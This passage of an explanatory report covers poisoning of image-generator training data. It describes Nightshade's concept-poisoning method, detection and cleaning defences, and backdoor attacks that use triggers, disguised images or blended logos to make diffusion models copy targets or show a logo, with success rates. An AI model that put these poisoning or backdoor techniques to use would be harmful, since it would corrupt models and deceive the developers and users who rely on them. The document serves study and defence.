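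Maintainers who copy from a site where anyone can upload images face a similar problem. Carlini and colleagues described an attack on Wikipedia's regular snapshots, in which someone changes an article so soon before a snapshot that editors can't undo the change in time. They estimated that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of the English articles, though the estimate ignores protections such as bans and limits on editing. They recommended holding back each snapshot until editors have had time to correct it. Meyer and colleagues similarly waited two weeks before copying new images from Wikimedia Commons. The delay gives moderators time to remove obvious vandalism, but they are unlikely to notice a picture with changes too small to see.

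Fixed copies also make it harder for people to withdraw their images. If a photographer deletes a picture from a website, anyone who later downloads the dataset from a list of addresses won't get the picture, but a hosted copy of the dataset will still include it. Aubin and colleagues say they will honour reasonable removal requests in new versions of MONET, but they plan to keep the old versions available.

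## Poisoned images and the filters meant to catch them

A hash check accepts any image that was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainer first downloaded it. A curator has to recognise such images to keep them out, and Nightshade is a program designed to make that difficult. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago described it in 2023 and released it to artists in early 2024. It changes a picture of a dog, for example, so slightly that people still see a dog. A generator trained on enough of these pictures may start drawing cats when asked for a dog.

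### How many images a concept has

The attack relies on concept sparsity, which Shan and colleagues measured in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million images that LAION selected for visual appeal. They treated each noun in the captions as a concept and counted the images whose captions used it. Over 92% of the concepts each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000. Ten words that people often use in prompts for the generator Midjourney were only slightly more common, appearing in the captions of 0.07% of the images on average.

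A model also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy" or "husky". The researchers therefore counted again, this time including images of related concepts, those whose names had similar CLIP embeddings. Over 92% of concepts still each had less than 0.2% of the dataset, or 1.2 million images. Both counts are rough, because alt text often leaves out what a picture shows. A photograph of a dog captioned "Max at the beach" isn't counted under "dog", though it also does little to teach the model that word.

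### Mislabelled and disguised poison

The simplest way to poison a concept is to mislabel images, for instance by pairing photographs of cats with captions about dogs. In tests on SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion from 2023, this took 500 to 1,000 images. Anyone who looked at these pairs would see the mistake, and a CLIP filter would probably reject most of them.

Stable Diffusion learns from compressed versions of images, which a separate network produces. Nightshade takes a real picture of a dog with a fitting caption and adjusts the pixels, within a limit meant to keep the change hard to see, until the compressed version resembles that of a cat. People still see a correctly captioned dog, and CLIP still scores the caption as a match, but the generator receives something like a cat with a caption about a dog.

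About 100 Nightshade images were enough to poison a concept in SDXL. They work better than mislabelled photographs because they vary less. Nightshade steers them all towards similar pictures of the replacement subject and uses captions closely tied to the target concept. The poison also worked on models other than the one used to make it, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly which generator will train on the images.

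The damage spread to related concepts. After the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", for example, the model also failed on prompts for a dragon and a castle from *The Lord of the Rings*. They grouped 2,000 concepts by how close their embeddings were to the poisoned concept's, then used a CLIP classifier to check how often SDXL drew the replacement subject.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in group | With 100 poisoned images | With 300 poisoned images |
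|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Very close | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| Close | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| Loosely related | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Unrelated | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The rate for unrelated concepts hardly changed when the researchers tripled the poison, so much of that 5% may be classifier error. Because the damage also spreads to closely related concepts, a user can't avoid it by asking for a husky instead of a dog. This spread also makes the attack easier to notice, since a developer who tests any of these words before release may see that something is wrong.

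When the researchers poisoned many concepts at once, the model deteriorated even on prompts they hadn't targeted. Its FID score (lower is better) rose from 15.0 when clean to 39.6 with 250 poisoned concepts, which is worse than the 35.5 of AttnGAN, a generator from 2017. With 500 poisoned concepts, the score was 47.4, close to the 49.4 of a program that outputs random noise.

This collapse is less surprising given how much poison it would take. At 100 images per concept, 250 concepts need 25,000 poisoned images. Added to an update with 100,000 clean images, they would make up a fifth of the training data, about the share that older attacks on image classifiers needed. The result shows that many separate attacks can add up, but not that a tiny share of poison can ruin a whole model.

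### From small training runs to billions of images

The headline figure of 100 images also comes from small training runs. Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images. For SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF, they took finished models and continued training them on 100,000 clean images plus the poison. (An appendix to the paper gives 50,000.)

Images captioned "dog" make up about 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic. An update of 100,000 images with the same share would include about 100 of them, so adding 100 poisoned ones would mean that half of the "dog" images were poisoned. SDXL's earlier training on hundreds of millions of images didn't protect it, because training shifts a network towards whatever data it currently receives. A company that regularly updates its model with newly scraped pictures could be vulnerable in the same way, as could a hobbyist who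 fine-tunes a model on a small collection.

Someone who trains from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic is in a different position. That dataset has about 600,000 images captioned "dog", so 100 poisoned ones would be one in 6,000. The paper's own measurements suggest that this is far too few. When the researchers varied the amount of clean data, the number of poisoned images they needed grew in proportion:

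$$n_{\text{poison}}\approx 0.02\times n_{\text{related}}$$

Here $n_{\text{related}}$ is the number of clean images of the target concept and its close relatives. For "dog", the formula gives at least 12,000 poisoned images, and more if images of puppies and huskies are included. If dogs are equally common in LAION-2B, it gives at least 46,000 for that dataset. For over 92% of the concepts in LAION-Aesthetic, it gives fewer than 24,000 poisoned images.

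These estimates extrapolate from a result on about a million images to datasets hundreds or thousands of times larger, so they could be badly wrong. A small training run uses each image many times, while a large one may use it only a few times. Nobody has published a test of Nightshade at full scale.

Even so, 12,000 images are only 0.002% of LAION-Aesthetic, and an attacker could make that many with ordinary hardware. Getting them into the dataset with the right captions would be harder, although the work on expired domains showed that an attacker can gain control of tens of thousands of listed images for very little money.

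Artists acting separately have a coordination problem because the 12,000 images all have to target the same concept and should push the model towards the same replacement. Dogs disguised as cats and dogs disguised as cars would partly cancel each other out. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reports over 2 million downloads of Nightshade by March 2025. The download count doesn't show how many altered pictures people have posted or which concepts they chose.

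An attack on a rare subject needs far fewer poisoned images. If a dataset has only 1,000 images related to an obscure kind of armour, the formula gives 20 poisoned ones. An illustrator's name may be rarer still, and the illustrator may have made most of the pictures labelled with it.

### Filters that the Nightshade team tried

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack, Nightshade, using 300 poisoned images for each concept. One defence flagged images with unusually high training error. A clean model has learned to associate captions about dogs with images whose compressed form is typical of dog pictures, so Nightshade images should produce larger errors. The filter caught only 47% of them and also flagged 10% of the clean images. Large errors are common even without poison because web data contains many strange pictures and poor captions. Removing everything unusual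 would also remove examples that a model needs to draw uncommon things.

Checking how well each caption fits its image worked far better on mislabelled images than on Nightshade images. In the mislabelled case, 91% of the images the filter flagged were poisoned (precision), and it flagged 89% of the poisoned images (recall). For Nightshade, precision fell to 63% and recall to 47%, again with 10% of clean images flagged.

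The researchers think the poison escaped because the two networks attend to different features. A CLIP-style model depends mostly on an image's general content. The generator's compression network must reproduce the original picture, so it preserves the fine detail that Nightshade changes. A caption filter built to share the generator's weaknesses might catch more of the poison, but the researchers left that for later work.

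The precision figures are also too optimistic for a real dataset, because they depend on how common poison is in the test:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here π is the share of images that are poisoned, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of clean images that the filter flags by mistake. With *r* = 47% and *f* = 10%, the filter reaches a precision of 63% only if about a quarter of the tested images are poisoned. If LAION-Aesthetic contained 12,000 poisoned images, the same filter would remove about 5,600 of them along with 60 million clean images. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the removed images would be poisoned.

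A developer who suspected that one concept had been poisoned could filter only the pictures of that concept. For "dog", this would remove about 60,000 clean images instead of 60 million. But the developer would first need a reason to suspect that particular concept.

Counting the captions that mention each concept might reveal an attack, since an attack adds images to a particular concept. To see how much the counts vary without an attack, the researchers repeatedly drew pairs of random samples of 500,000 images from LAION-5B. On average, about a fifth of the concepts were over 30% more common in one sample than in the other. Adding 300 poisoned images to the million-image dataset changed the count by less than 30% for over 91% of the concepts they attacked. A cut-off of 30% would therefore raise many false alarms and miss most of the attacks.

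That cut-off is crude, though, because random variation is proportionally larger for rare concepts than for common ones. With 1,200 images of a concept, two samples would typically differ by about 4%, so an extra 300 images would stand out. A better filter would adjust the cut-off to the number of images of each concept. It would still work poorly on a large dataset, where an attack may increase a concept's count by only 2%, because news, fashion and changes in the crawl can easily cause an increase of that size.

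Recaptioning discards the attacker's text, which should repair most mislabelled images, because a captioning model will describe a picture of a cat as a cat. With Nightshade, however, the original caption was already correct. BLIP, the captioning model in this test, usually recognised the dog and captioned it as one, which recreated the harmful pair. Recaptioning reduced the attack's success rate by less than 6%.

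The researchers also looked for outliers among gradients, the changes that each image would make to the network's parameters, but this didn't reliably separate the poisoned images either. The gradients of ordinary web images vary widely too, so an unusual gradient is probably as weak a sign of poisoning as a large training error.

The tests of these filters favoured the attacker by using 300 poisoned images, when the attack on SDXL needed only 100. A filter with 47% recall still leaves 159 of the 300, so removing the flagged images lowered the success rate by less than 5% for the training-error filter and less than 4% for the caption filter. If the attacker had planted only 110 images, the same filters would have left about 58, and the attack might have failed more often.

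Filters can also be compared by how much extra poison they force an attacker to plant. If a filter catches a share *r* of the poison, the attacker needs about 1/(1 − *r*) times as many images to leave the same number in the dataset. With the caption filter, an attacker needs about nine times as many mislabelled images, but not quite twice as many Nightshade images. The Nightshade increase is a small obstacle to someone who can make poison automatically, but a larger one to artists who each upload a few pictures.

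### A detector trained on Nightshade's own output

Shan told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI*, that the team had designed the poison to be very hard to separate from good data. The filter tests in the team's paper support this, but those filters all look for side effects of poisoning, such as a large error or a poor caption. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) looks for Nightshade's alterations directly.

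Anyone who wants to defeat a protection tool can download it, because artists need to be able to download it too. The LightShed team ran such tools on ordinary pictures to produce clean and poisoned versions of each, then trained a network to recognise the difference. The exact changes vary with the picture, but "it's still the same process that is applied", Foerster told Fast Company Middle East.

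*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the detector works. The network ignores what an image shows and tries to reconstruct only the added pattern, written $\hat\delta$. A program then measures the entropy of that pattern:

$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the pattern that has the value *v*. If the network finds nothing and returns a blank pattern, every value is the same and the entropy is zero. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the program marks the image as altered and subtracts the pattern to recover a clean version:

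$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

In tests on Nightshade, LightShed detected 99.98% of the poisoned images and passed all the clean ones. At that rate, it would miss two or three of 12,000 poisoned images. An attacker who wanted 100 to get through would have to plant about half a million, or 5,000 times as many as without the filter.

A test without false alarms doesn't prove that a web dataset would produce none. But even if LightShed wrongly flagged one clean image in 10,000, a developer would lose only 60,000 of the 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic. Most of the flagged images might then be clean, but losing them would hardly matter. The filters in the Nightshade paper would have discarded a thousand times as many clean images.

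Foerster and colleagues report that a single trained LightShed model could also recognise poison from different protection methods, including Glaze, the Chicago team's tool against imitation of an artist's style. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* suggests this is because current tools all produce fairly regular patterns drawn from a small part of the possible changes. The paper also explores less regular patterns that might be harder to learn.

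The LightShed project page describes the detection step as a search for known techniques, which the network learns from publicly available examples, so success at this step doesn't show that it can detect any possible poison. If the Chicago team changed Nightshade substantially, someone might have to collect new examples and retrain the detector. Poison made with an attacker's private tool would be harder to detect, because nobody else could generate training pairs with it. LightShed therefore affects artists, who depend on public software, more than a determined saboteur.

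LightShed's code is available only on request and only for research. The method is public, however, and a company that can train an image generator could presumably build its own version. Running a detector once over each image should also take little compute compared with training a much larger network on the same images.

### Cleaning images without knowing the tool

Developers may not need a detector for each tool if they can clean images with a general method. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, used ordinary image generators that edit pictures from written instructions. They instructed the models to remove the noise, without giving any information about the protection. In eight case studies, this weakened or removed six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against manipulated faces.

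In one case study, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, a tool that, like Glaze, tries to prevent imitation of an artist's style. They then checked whether a CLIP classifier placed Van Gogh among the three most likely styles of each generated image. It did so for 1.3% of images when the protection was intact. This rose to 48.2% after cleaning with INSIGHT, a method designed to remove such protection, and to 74.6% after cleaning with the general-purpose model FLUX.

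The researchers didn't test the method on Nightshade. It may well work, since Nightshade also makes small changes to the pixels, but the evidence is indirect. Nightshade has to affect training on many images, while Mist protects a handful of pictures used for fine-tuning. A cleaning model may also compress images with a network much like the one Nightshade targets, in which case the poison could affect the cleaning too.

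Pleimling and colleagues tried to anticipate this kind of cleaning by modifying a tool that protects face photographs so that it took the cleaning model into account when choosing its alterations. Of 17 photographs that the model had previously cleaned successfully, only about three resisted it after the change. More capable image models were generally better at removing protection, which suggests that today's altered pictures will become easier to clean, and artists can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

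Cleaning all 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic would be a large job, but feasible. At one second per image, it would take one graphics processor 19 years, or a thousand of them about a week. Damage to the clean images may be a bigger problem, because the model redraws each picture and changes some of its details. A developer would do less damage by running a detector first and cleaning or deleting only the images it flags.

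Pleimling and colleagues also questioned LightShed's ability to clean images. They protected photographs of cats with Mist, cleaned them with LightShed and trained a generator on the results. Fifteen people compared its images with those from a generator trained on unprotected photographs, and preferred the second generator's images in over 85% of the comparisons. The researchers concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist effectively.

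That conclusion goes a little too far. The same participants showed no significant preference between images made from unprotected photographs and images made from photographs still protected by Mist. Mist therefore had little visible effect in this test, and LightShed's attempt to remove it may have caused the damage. The result also concerns cleaning images, and a developer who only wants to keep poison out of a huge dataset can delete flagged images instead of repairing them.

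### Comparing images across a whole dataset

Other researchers have tried to detect poison without first learning what one particular tool's output looks like. *TraceGuard* (2026) reviews several of these methods. ASSET trains a model to separate clean from poisoned data and uses the result to decide how many examples to remove. DataElixir reconstructs suspicious images with a diffusion model and then relabels them. RoCLIP and OTCCLIP re-pair images and captions while a CLIP-style model is training, so that the model is less likely to learn a planted pair.

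TraceGuard compares examples across a dataset and is meant to work even when each image seems to fit its caption. Its premise is that poor quality and harmful influence are different. This matches the results for Nightshade, whose images can be good pictures with accurate captions. Comparing images across a dataset could in principle reveal that thousands of dog pictures share an odd resemblance to cats, even if none looks suspicious alone.

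Much of this work concerns classifiers and models that match images with text, so its success rates may not carry over to generators. The method also has to work when poison is extremely rare. A detector that performs well when one image in 20 is poisoned may be of little use when one in 50,000 is, for the same reason that the caption filter's precision drops so sharply.

### The Chicago team's replies and the evidence of harm

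The Chicago team had already responded to a similar challenge to Glaze in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). They argued that IMPRESS, a method for removing Glaze, worked poorly for artists who weren't already famous enough to be in the model's original training data. They also objected to how its developers had measured success, and found that it damaged clean images. These criticisms suggest useful tests for any cleaning method, but they don't address LightShed's detection result, since a detector can be useful without restoring a picture.

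The Nightshade team's case for the tool doesn't require it to be undetectable. According to DailyAI, the team told critics after the release that the goal was "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that licensing images becomes a realistic alternative. Building and updating a detector does cost a developer something, but if one detector works for a whole dataset, that cost is probably much smaller than the cost of licensing millions of images.

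In March 2025, Chicago magazine reported that Stanley Wu, a doctoral student on the team, was studying how to mislead the models that write captions. This could matter to developers who rely on recaptioning, because their own software would mislabel the images. Combining this attack with Nightshade would need some care. If Nightshade altered a picture of a dog so that the generator processed it as a cat, and the captioning model also labelled it "cat", the caption would match the alteration and the picture would do little harm.

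There is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a released image generator. Timing may be part of the reason. Shan confirmed to Keegan that the tool can't affect images scraped before an artist applied it, and LAION compiled its largest lists of image addresses before Nightshade existed. An artist can still get an altered image into later downloads by putting it at a listed address, unless the downloader checks files against the published hashes.

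The lack of reports doesn't prove that the poison has had no effect. Companies rarely describe failed training runs, and one that noticed damage could return to an earlier version of its model and remove the suspicious data before anyone outside knew. A mild effect on one concept would also be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary weaknesses in the data. Researchers could learn more by running a detector such as LightShed on a recent web crawl and counting the altered images for each concept. If a few hundred of the hundreds of thousands of "dog" images were altered, the 2% estimate would suggest that they would do little harm to a model trained from scratch.

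## Poisoned data that makes a model copy

Artists use Nightshade to stop a model from drawing a subject correctly, but other kinds of poison teach a model to reproduce a particular picture or logo. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe how a copyright owner could do this in order to sue the developer, by planting poisoned data and then prompting the finished model until it produces a copy of their picture.

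Almost all the experiments further trained an existing model on a small dataset, from a few images to about 100,000. The copying rates they report therefore don't apply to models trained from scratch on billions of images.

### Triggers on repeated images

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) started with a simple attack that others had developed for image classifiers. They added a small pattern (a trigger) to pictures of various subjects and changed the captions to name one target subject. In one test, the target was a garbage truck, and the researchers altered 10% of the Imagenette photographs of other subjects. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the whole set and prompted it for 1,000 pictures of a garbage truck. Of these, 54% showed the trigger with some other subject. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the trigger, although no training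 photograph of a garbage truck had it.

This is less surprising given how many poisoned images shared the caption. If Imagenette's ten classes are equal in size, a tenth of the images in the other nine adds 0.9 poisoned images for every real photograph of a garbage truck, so about 47% of the images with that caption had the trigger. The trigger was still more common in the output, at 73%.

To connect this with copying, Pan and colleagues compared placing the trigger on random images with placing it on images that already had duplicates in the training set. They used SSCD to compare each generated picture with its closest training image, then plotted the 200 highest scores. Poisoning the duplicates raised these scores from below 0.3 to much higher values. They give no rate of copying and count a score as low as 0.3 as a striking resemblance, so the result isn't comparable with rates based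 on the usual threshold of 0.5.

Duplicates also seemed to strengthen the poisoning. At a 5% poisoning rate on Imagenette, the share of outputs with the trigger and the wrong subject rose from 33.8% to 37.8% when the trigger was on duplicated images. At a 10% rate, it rose only from 54.0% to 54.5%. Differences this small could be due to chance in samples of 1,000 images, although all eight comparisons in the paper went in the same direction. Deduplication should help against this attack because it removes repeated images whether or not they contain a trigger.

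### One picture spread over many images

In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the target picture never enters the training data. They divided it into about five elements, such as a cartoon character's tail and eyes, and made many new images that each showed one element in different surroundings, with a caption describing it. After fine-tuning, a prompt listing all the elements could lead the model to put them back together.

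They tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 Pokémon pictures as targets and the other Pokémon pictures as clean data. A second test used 20 pictures from the generator Midjourney as targets and 3,000 LAION images as clean data. They counted copies using the usual SSCD threshold of 0.5. When poison made up 10% of the training data, the model copied the target in 32.9% of outputs for Pokémon and 47.6% for Midjourney. With 5% poison, the rates were 9.1% and 17.1%.

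These rates depend heavily on the set-up. *ME* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same attack on Pokémon pictures with 10% poison and reported copies in only 14.6% of outputs. *CopyrightShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported them in 65.0%. The choice of targets may explain some of the difference, because not every picture is easy to divide into elements. Yang and colleagues had much less success with emoji, pictures of birds and characters from another cartoon.

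Wang and colleagues also tested larger datasets, keeping the number of poisoned images at 118 on average while adding more clean ones.

| Clean images | Share of poison | Outputs that copied the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

A rate of 1.1%, or about one output in 90, could be enough for a copyright owner who needs only one copy for a lawsuit. But the attack weakens quickly as the dataset grows. Doubling the clean data from 30,000 to 60,000 images cut the rate to about a quarter of what it was, so 118 poisoned images would probably produce no copies in a dataset of billions. Using fewer poisoned images also weakened the attack. With 10,000 clean images, 36 poisoned ones produced copies in 3.7% of outputs, and six produced none.

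The paper's title refers to a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion. With 10% poisoned data, version 1.1 copied Pokémon targets in 8.6% of outputs and version 1.4 did so in 32.9%. These versions differ mainly in how long they had trained, so the comparison doesn't show that newer kinds of model are more vulnerable.

An attacker also needs control of the captions, because each element must appear with words that describe it. Wang and colleagues suggest planting the images through expired domains, but acknowledge that changing the captions would be harder. Publishing a small, attractive dataset for others to fine-tune on would be easier.

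### Pictures hidden in the compressed version

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, hid the target differently. Like Nightshade, their method alters an ordinary picture until its compressed version resembles another picture's, in this case the target's. A person might see a photograph of a water bottle, while the model learns from something close to a water bottle with a large letter A on it.

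Most of their tests used only three or four disguised images and no clean ones. The researchers used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for whatever a few images have in common without changing the model. Prompts with that word then produced the hidden letter. In other tests, they recovered Van Gogh's sunflowers from what looked like drawings of houses, and the style of *The Starry Night* from what looked like watercolours. The sunflowers were harder to hide than the letter. The drawings needed a blurred background in the colours of the original painting, and a white background did not work.

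In one test that included clean data, Lu and colleagues took a model that generates faces and trained it further on 1,000 clean photographs and 100 disguised ones (20 copies each of five pictures). Three of the 20 faces it then generated had the hidden letter on them. With so few outputs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%. The model had also learned only a simple symbol, which is easier to teach than a whole picture.

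### What a duplicate search compares

Duplicate detectors usually compare whole images, but the poisoned images in these attacks can all look different. In the Pokémon test, the poisoned image most similar to the target had an average SSCD score of 0.44, while the most similar clean image scored 0.49. A cut-off low enough to catch the poisoned images would also have removed clean ones. MONET used a much higher cut-off of 0.75.

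Those scores measure how similar the poisoned images are to the target. A duplicate search would compare the poisoned images with one another, and two that share a large element could be more alike than either is to the target. SSCD can sometimes recognise an object pasted from one image into another, so it might catch some of the poisoned images. But removing every such match would also delete many clean images, such as advertisements that show the same product.

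The model still learns each element through repetition. With 118 poisoned images and about five elements, each element appears roughly 24 times, always with a similar phrase in the caption. As with product templates, using that phrase in a prompt can then make the model reproduce the repeated element.

The caption of a poisoned picture doesn't have to mention the part that the model learns to copy. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended a logo into varied pictures without changing their captions, then fine-tuned SDXL on them. The logo appeared in 45% of outputs when every training picture had it, and in 10.5% when a quarter did, although the prompts didn't ask for it. The attack needed far fewer poisoned pictures when the logo was linked to a word. After the researchers added it only to pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5% of the dataset was enough to produce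 the logo in 48.5% of outputs for prompts containing "backpack". Copying an object rather than a whole training image still counts as memorisation under the broader definition.

The logo can also spread to other models. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures from the first, the second model also produced the logo. Removing duplicates wouldn't prevent this, because the generated pictures differ from one another.

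### How deduplication changes the share of poison

Deduplication removes clean images as well as poison, so it can increase the share of any poison it misses. Suppose a dataset has *n* clean images of a concept, a fraction *r* of which are redundant. If *m* poisoned images remain after deduplication, their share is:

$$\frac{m}{m+(1-r)\,n}$$

For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 clean images, 400 of them redundant, and 100 poisoned images. Before deduplication, the poison makes up 100 of 1,100 images, or 9.1%. Deduplication leaves 600 clean images, and the poison's new share depends on how varied the poisoned images were.

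| The 100 poisoned images | Poisoned images left | Share after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one image | 1 | 0.17% |
| Five images with 20 copies each | 5 | 0.83% |
| All different | 100 | 14.3% |

These figures are arithmetic, not measured effects. None of the attack studies trained a model on the same poisoned dataset before and after deduplication.

The closest evidence for the last row comes from Wang and colleagues' test with 118 poisoned images. Copying rose from 15.7% to 25.2% of outputs when the 118 were mixed with 5,000 clean images instead of 10,000, so a larger share of poison seems to cause more copying. But the extra clean images in that test weren't duplicates, and removing duplicates may have a smaller effect than removing varied images.

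The face experiment by Lu and colleagues resembles the middle row, with five disguised pictures each repeated 20 times. Deduplication would have cut the poison from 9.1% of the training data to 0.5%, assuming all the clean photographs were different. That might have stopped the attack, but the researchers didn't test it.

*What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes an attack that deduplication would only have weakened. The researchers collected 125 pictures of one brand of cola, removed the brand name from the captions and repeated the pictures to make 500. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these and 100,000 other captioned images. From the third pass over the data, most outputs for "cola" had a logo like that brand's. Removing exact copies would still have left 125 pictures linking "cola" to the brand's logo.

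Deduplication can reduce the share of poison far more than it can usually increase it. If the poison consists of 100 copies, its share falls by a factor of 55. If every poisoned image survives, the share grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *r*), which is about 1.7 in the example and 1.5 for a dataset like LAION-2B, where about a third of the images are duplicates. The increase could be larger for a concept with unusually many duplicates, such as a famous painting. If 90% of its clean images are redundant, the share of varied poison could grow almost tenfold.

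### Checks before training

A curator can test for disguised images by compressing each image with the compression network, then turning it back into a picture with that network's counterpart. An ordinary photograph looks much the same afterwards, but a disguised one comes back looking like the hidden target. Lu and colleagues measured how much each image changed and chose thresholds that caught all their disguises. Of 100 ordinary photographs, the threshold for hidden styles wrongly flagged none, the one for the sunflowers flagged two and the one for the letter flagged 42.

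The researchers chose each threshold using the same three or four disguised images they were testing, so the results are probably too optimistic. Even a false-alarm rate of 2% would flag 12 million clean images in a dataset of 600 million. But the check may be hard to evade. When the researchers disguised the letter in ways that passed the check, the model no longer learned the letter.

A curator who already has the target picture can do better by comparing its compressed version with those of the training images. In the test, this method found every disguised image without a false alarm. It could help a court or a developer investigate a particular complaint, but it can't reveal a target that nobody has thought to check.

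Finding a repeated logo requires looking at several images together. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could hardly tell their poisoned images from clean ones when shown one at a time. When they showed it several at once and asked about repeated patterns, it could find the logo. They give examples but no detection rate, and consider the method too expensive for large datasets. A curator would also have to choose which images to show together, since a small random batch from a web dataset would rarely include two poisoned ones. Grouping images by subject might help if the attacker had concentrated the poisoned images on one subject.

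*TraceGuard* (2026) compares examples across a dataset, ranks them by several features and uses the agreement between the rankings to decide which to remove. It doesn't need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, which a curator wouldn't have. But it targets attacks that change the links between images and text in general, and poison that makes a model copy may leave different signs.

### Repairs after training

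A poisoned model's output can help reveal the poison. Pan and colleagues ran detectors on generated images instead of training images, because the trigger was more common there. They measured the chance that a detector would rank a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For a faint trigger in 5% of the images, one detector improved from 56% to 77%. This works for a fixed pattern that appears in many outputs, but an attack that makes the model copy one picture may not be visible in its output until someone enters the right prompt.

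Guo and colleagues developed CopyrightShield to defend against the attack that spreads a picture over many images. They start with a copied output and estimate how much each training image contributed to the copied elements. The estimate accounts for position because they found that the model memorises where each element belongs in the picture. They then retrain the model with a penalty for learning from the suspicious images.

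In a test on web images, 10% of them poisoned, CopyrightShield found 57% of the poisoned images, and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Retraining reduced copying from 51.9% of outputs to 21.7%. On Pokémon pictures, copying fell from 65.0% to 30.5%, while two more general defences reduced it only to 49.7% and 45.2%. CopyrightShield is an improvement, but a model that copies a protected picture in about a fifth of its outputs is still a problem for its developer.

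The missed poison probably explains part of the remaining copying. In the Pokémon test, the detector found about 60% of the poisoned images. Deleting the images it flagged would still leave poison at about 4% of the dataset, and in the same study, 5% poison caused copying in 59.3% of outputs. When Guo and colleagues used only detection, the copying rate was 51.7%, so most of the improvement came from combining detection with the new training method.

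The defence also requires someone to discover the copying first, and its developers tested it only against the original attack. Yang and colleagues later strengthened that attack by putting several elements in each poisoned image. With six poisoned images and 500 clean ones, the original attack never produced a copy, while the strongest new version produced one in 12.7% of outputs. The poisoned images were too different from the target to count as copies, and their highest SSCD scores averaged 0.47.

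Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't check its training data or retrain it from the start. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) therefore favours checking prompts as users enter them, by changing how much attention the model gives to words and testing how it responds. Copying attacks may be harder to detect this way because their prompts are ordinary descriptions of a picture. The check also wouldn't stop a copyright owner from seeking evidence against an openly available model, because the owner can run the model without it.

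## Curation in image models since 2024

While preparing Stable Diffusion 3, Stability AI compared models trained with and without deduplication, and tried persistently to extract copies of training images from them. OpenAI had made a similar comparison earlier, but tried each prompt only once. Webster had searched much harder for copies, but in versions of Stable Diffusion that differed in other ways besides deduplication.

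### The test for Stable Diffusion 3

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes computing SSCD embeddings for the training images, sorting them into 16,000 clusters and searching each cluster for near-duplicates. The program goes through the images in order, skips any it has already removed, and removes every image that is too similar to the current one. If A comes first and matches B, and B matches C but A doesn't, the program removes B and keeps A and C. This prevents a chain of small differences from deleting unrelated pictures, though the result depends on the order of the images.

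To measure the effect, the researchers trained two small models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They removed only exact duplicates from the first model's data, but also removed near-duplicates (images with an SSCD similarity above 0.5) from the second's. They then attacked both models with the method from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, using the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images. With the original requirement of ten matching pictures per prompt, the second model produced a fifth as many potentially memorised images as the first. It also produced fewer than the first when the researchers required fewer or more matches.

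This is the best evidence so far that removing near-duplicates from web data reduces copying. The benefit over raw web data is probably larger, since the first model's data already had no exact duplicates.

The factor of five is less certain than it looks, because the attack flags prompts that keep producing the same picture and doesn't check those pictures against the training data. The prompts also seem to come from the dataset before deduplication. If a picture had 50 near-duplicates with different captions, the second model trained on only one of those captions, so some of the other 49 prompts may have failed just because they were missing from its training data. The attack also used only heavily duplicated images, so it couldn't show whether the models copied pictures that occur once.

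Stable Diffusion 3 itself is much larger than the two test models, and Esser and colleagues don't report attacking it.

### How later models find duplicates

Other developers have adopted the same approach. In *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the company HiDream.ai reports searching its dataset with SSCD and 16,000 clusters and removing about 20% of the images. It says it did this partly to lower the risk of memorisation.

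Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) describes a faster version of Stability AI's search. A perceptual hash first removes the closest copies. Another program then links each remaining image to its 100 nearest neighbours and looks for densely linked groups. Eight graphics processors can search a billion images in about eight hours. At the developers' assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the search costs $128, excluding the cost of computing the embeddings. Training the model cost about $628,000, so any developer of a large model can now afford the search.

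Tencent kept less than 45% of a pool of over 10 billion images, according to its *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). It removed exact copies by file hash at the start, and a final search of embedding clusters removed only about 0.5% of the data. By Webster's estimates, about a tenth of LAION-2B would still be duplicates after the same first step. Tencent's final search may have removed less because filters run between the two steps had already removed many near-duplicates, such as advertisements with logos. The report doesn't give the similarity cut-off, which may also have been very strict.

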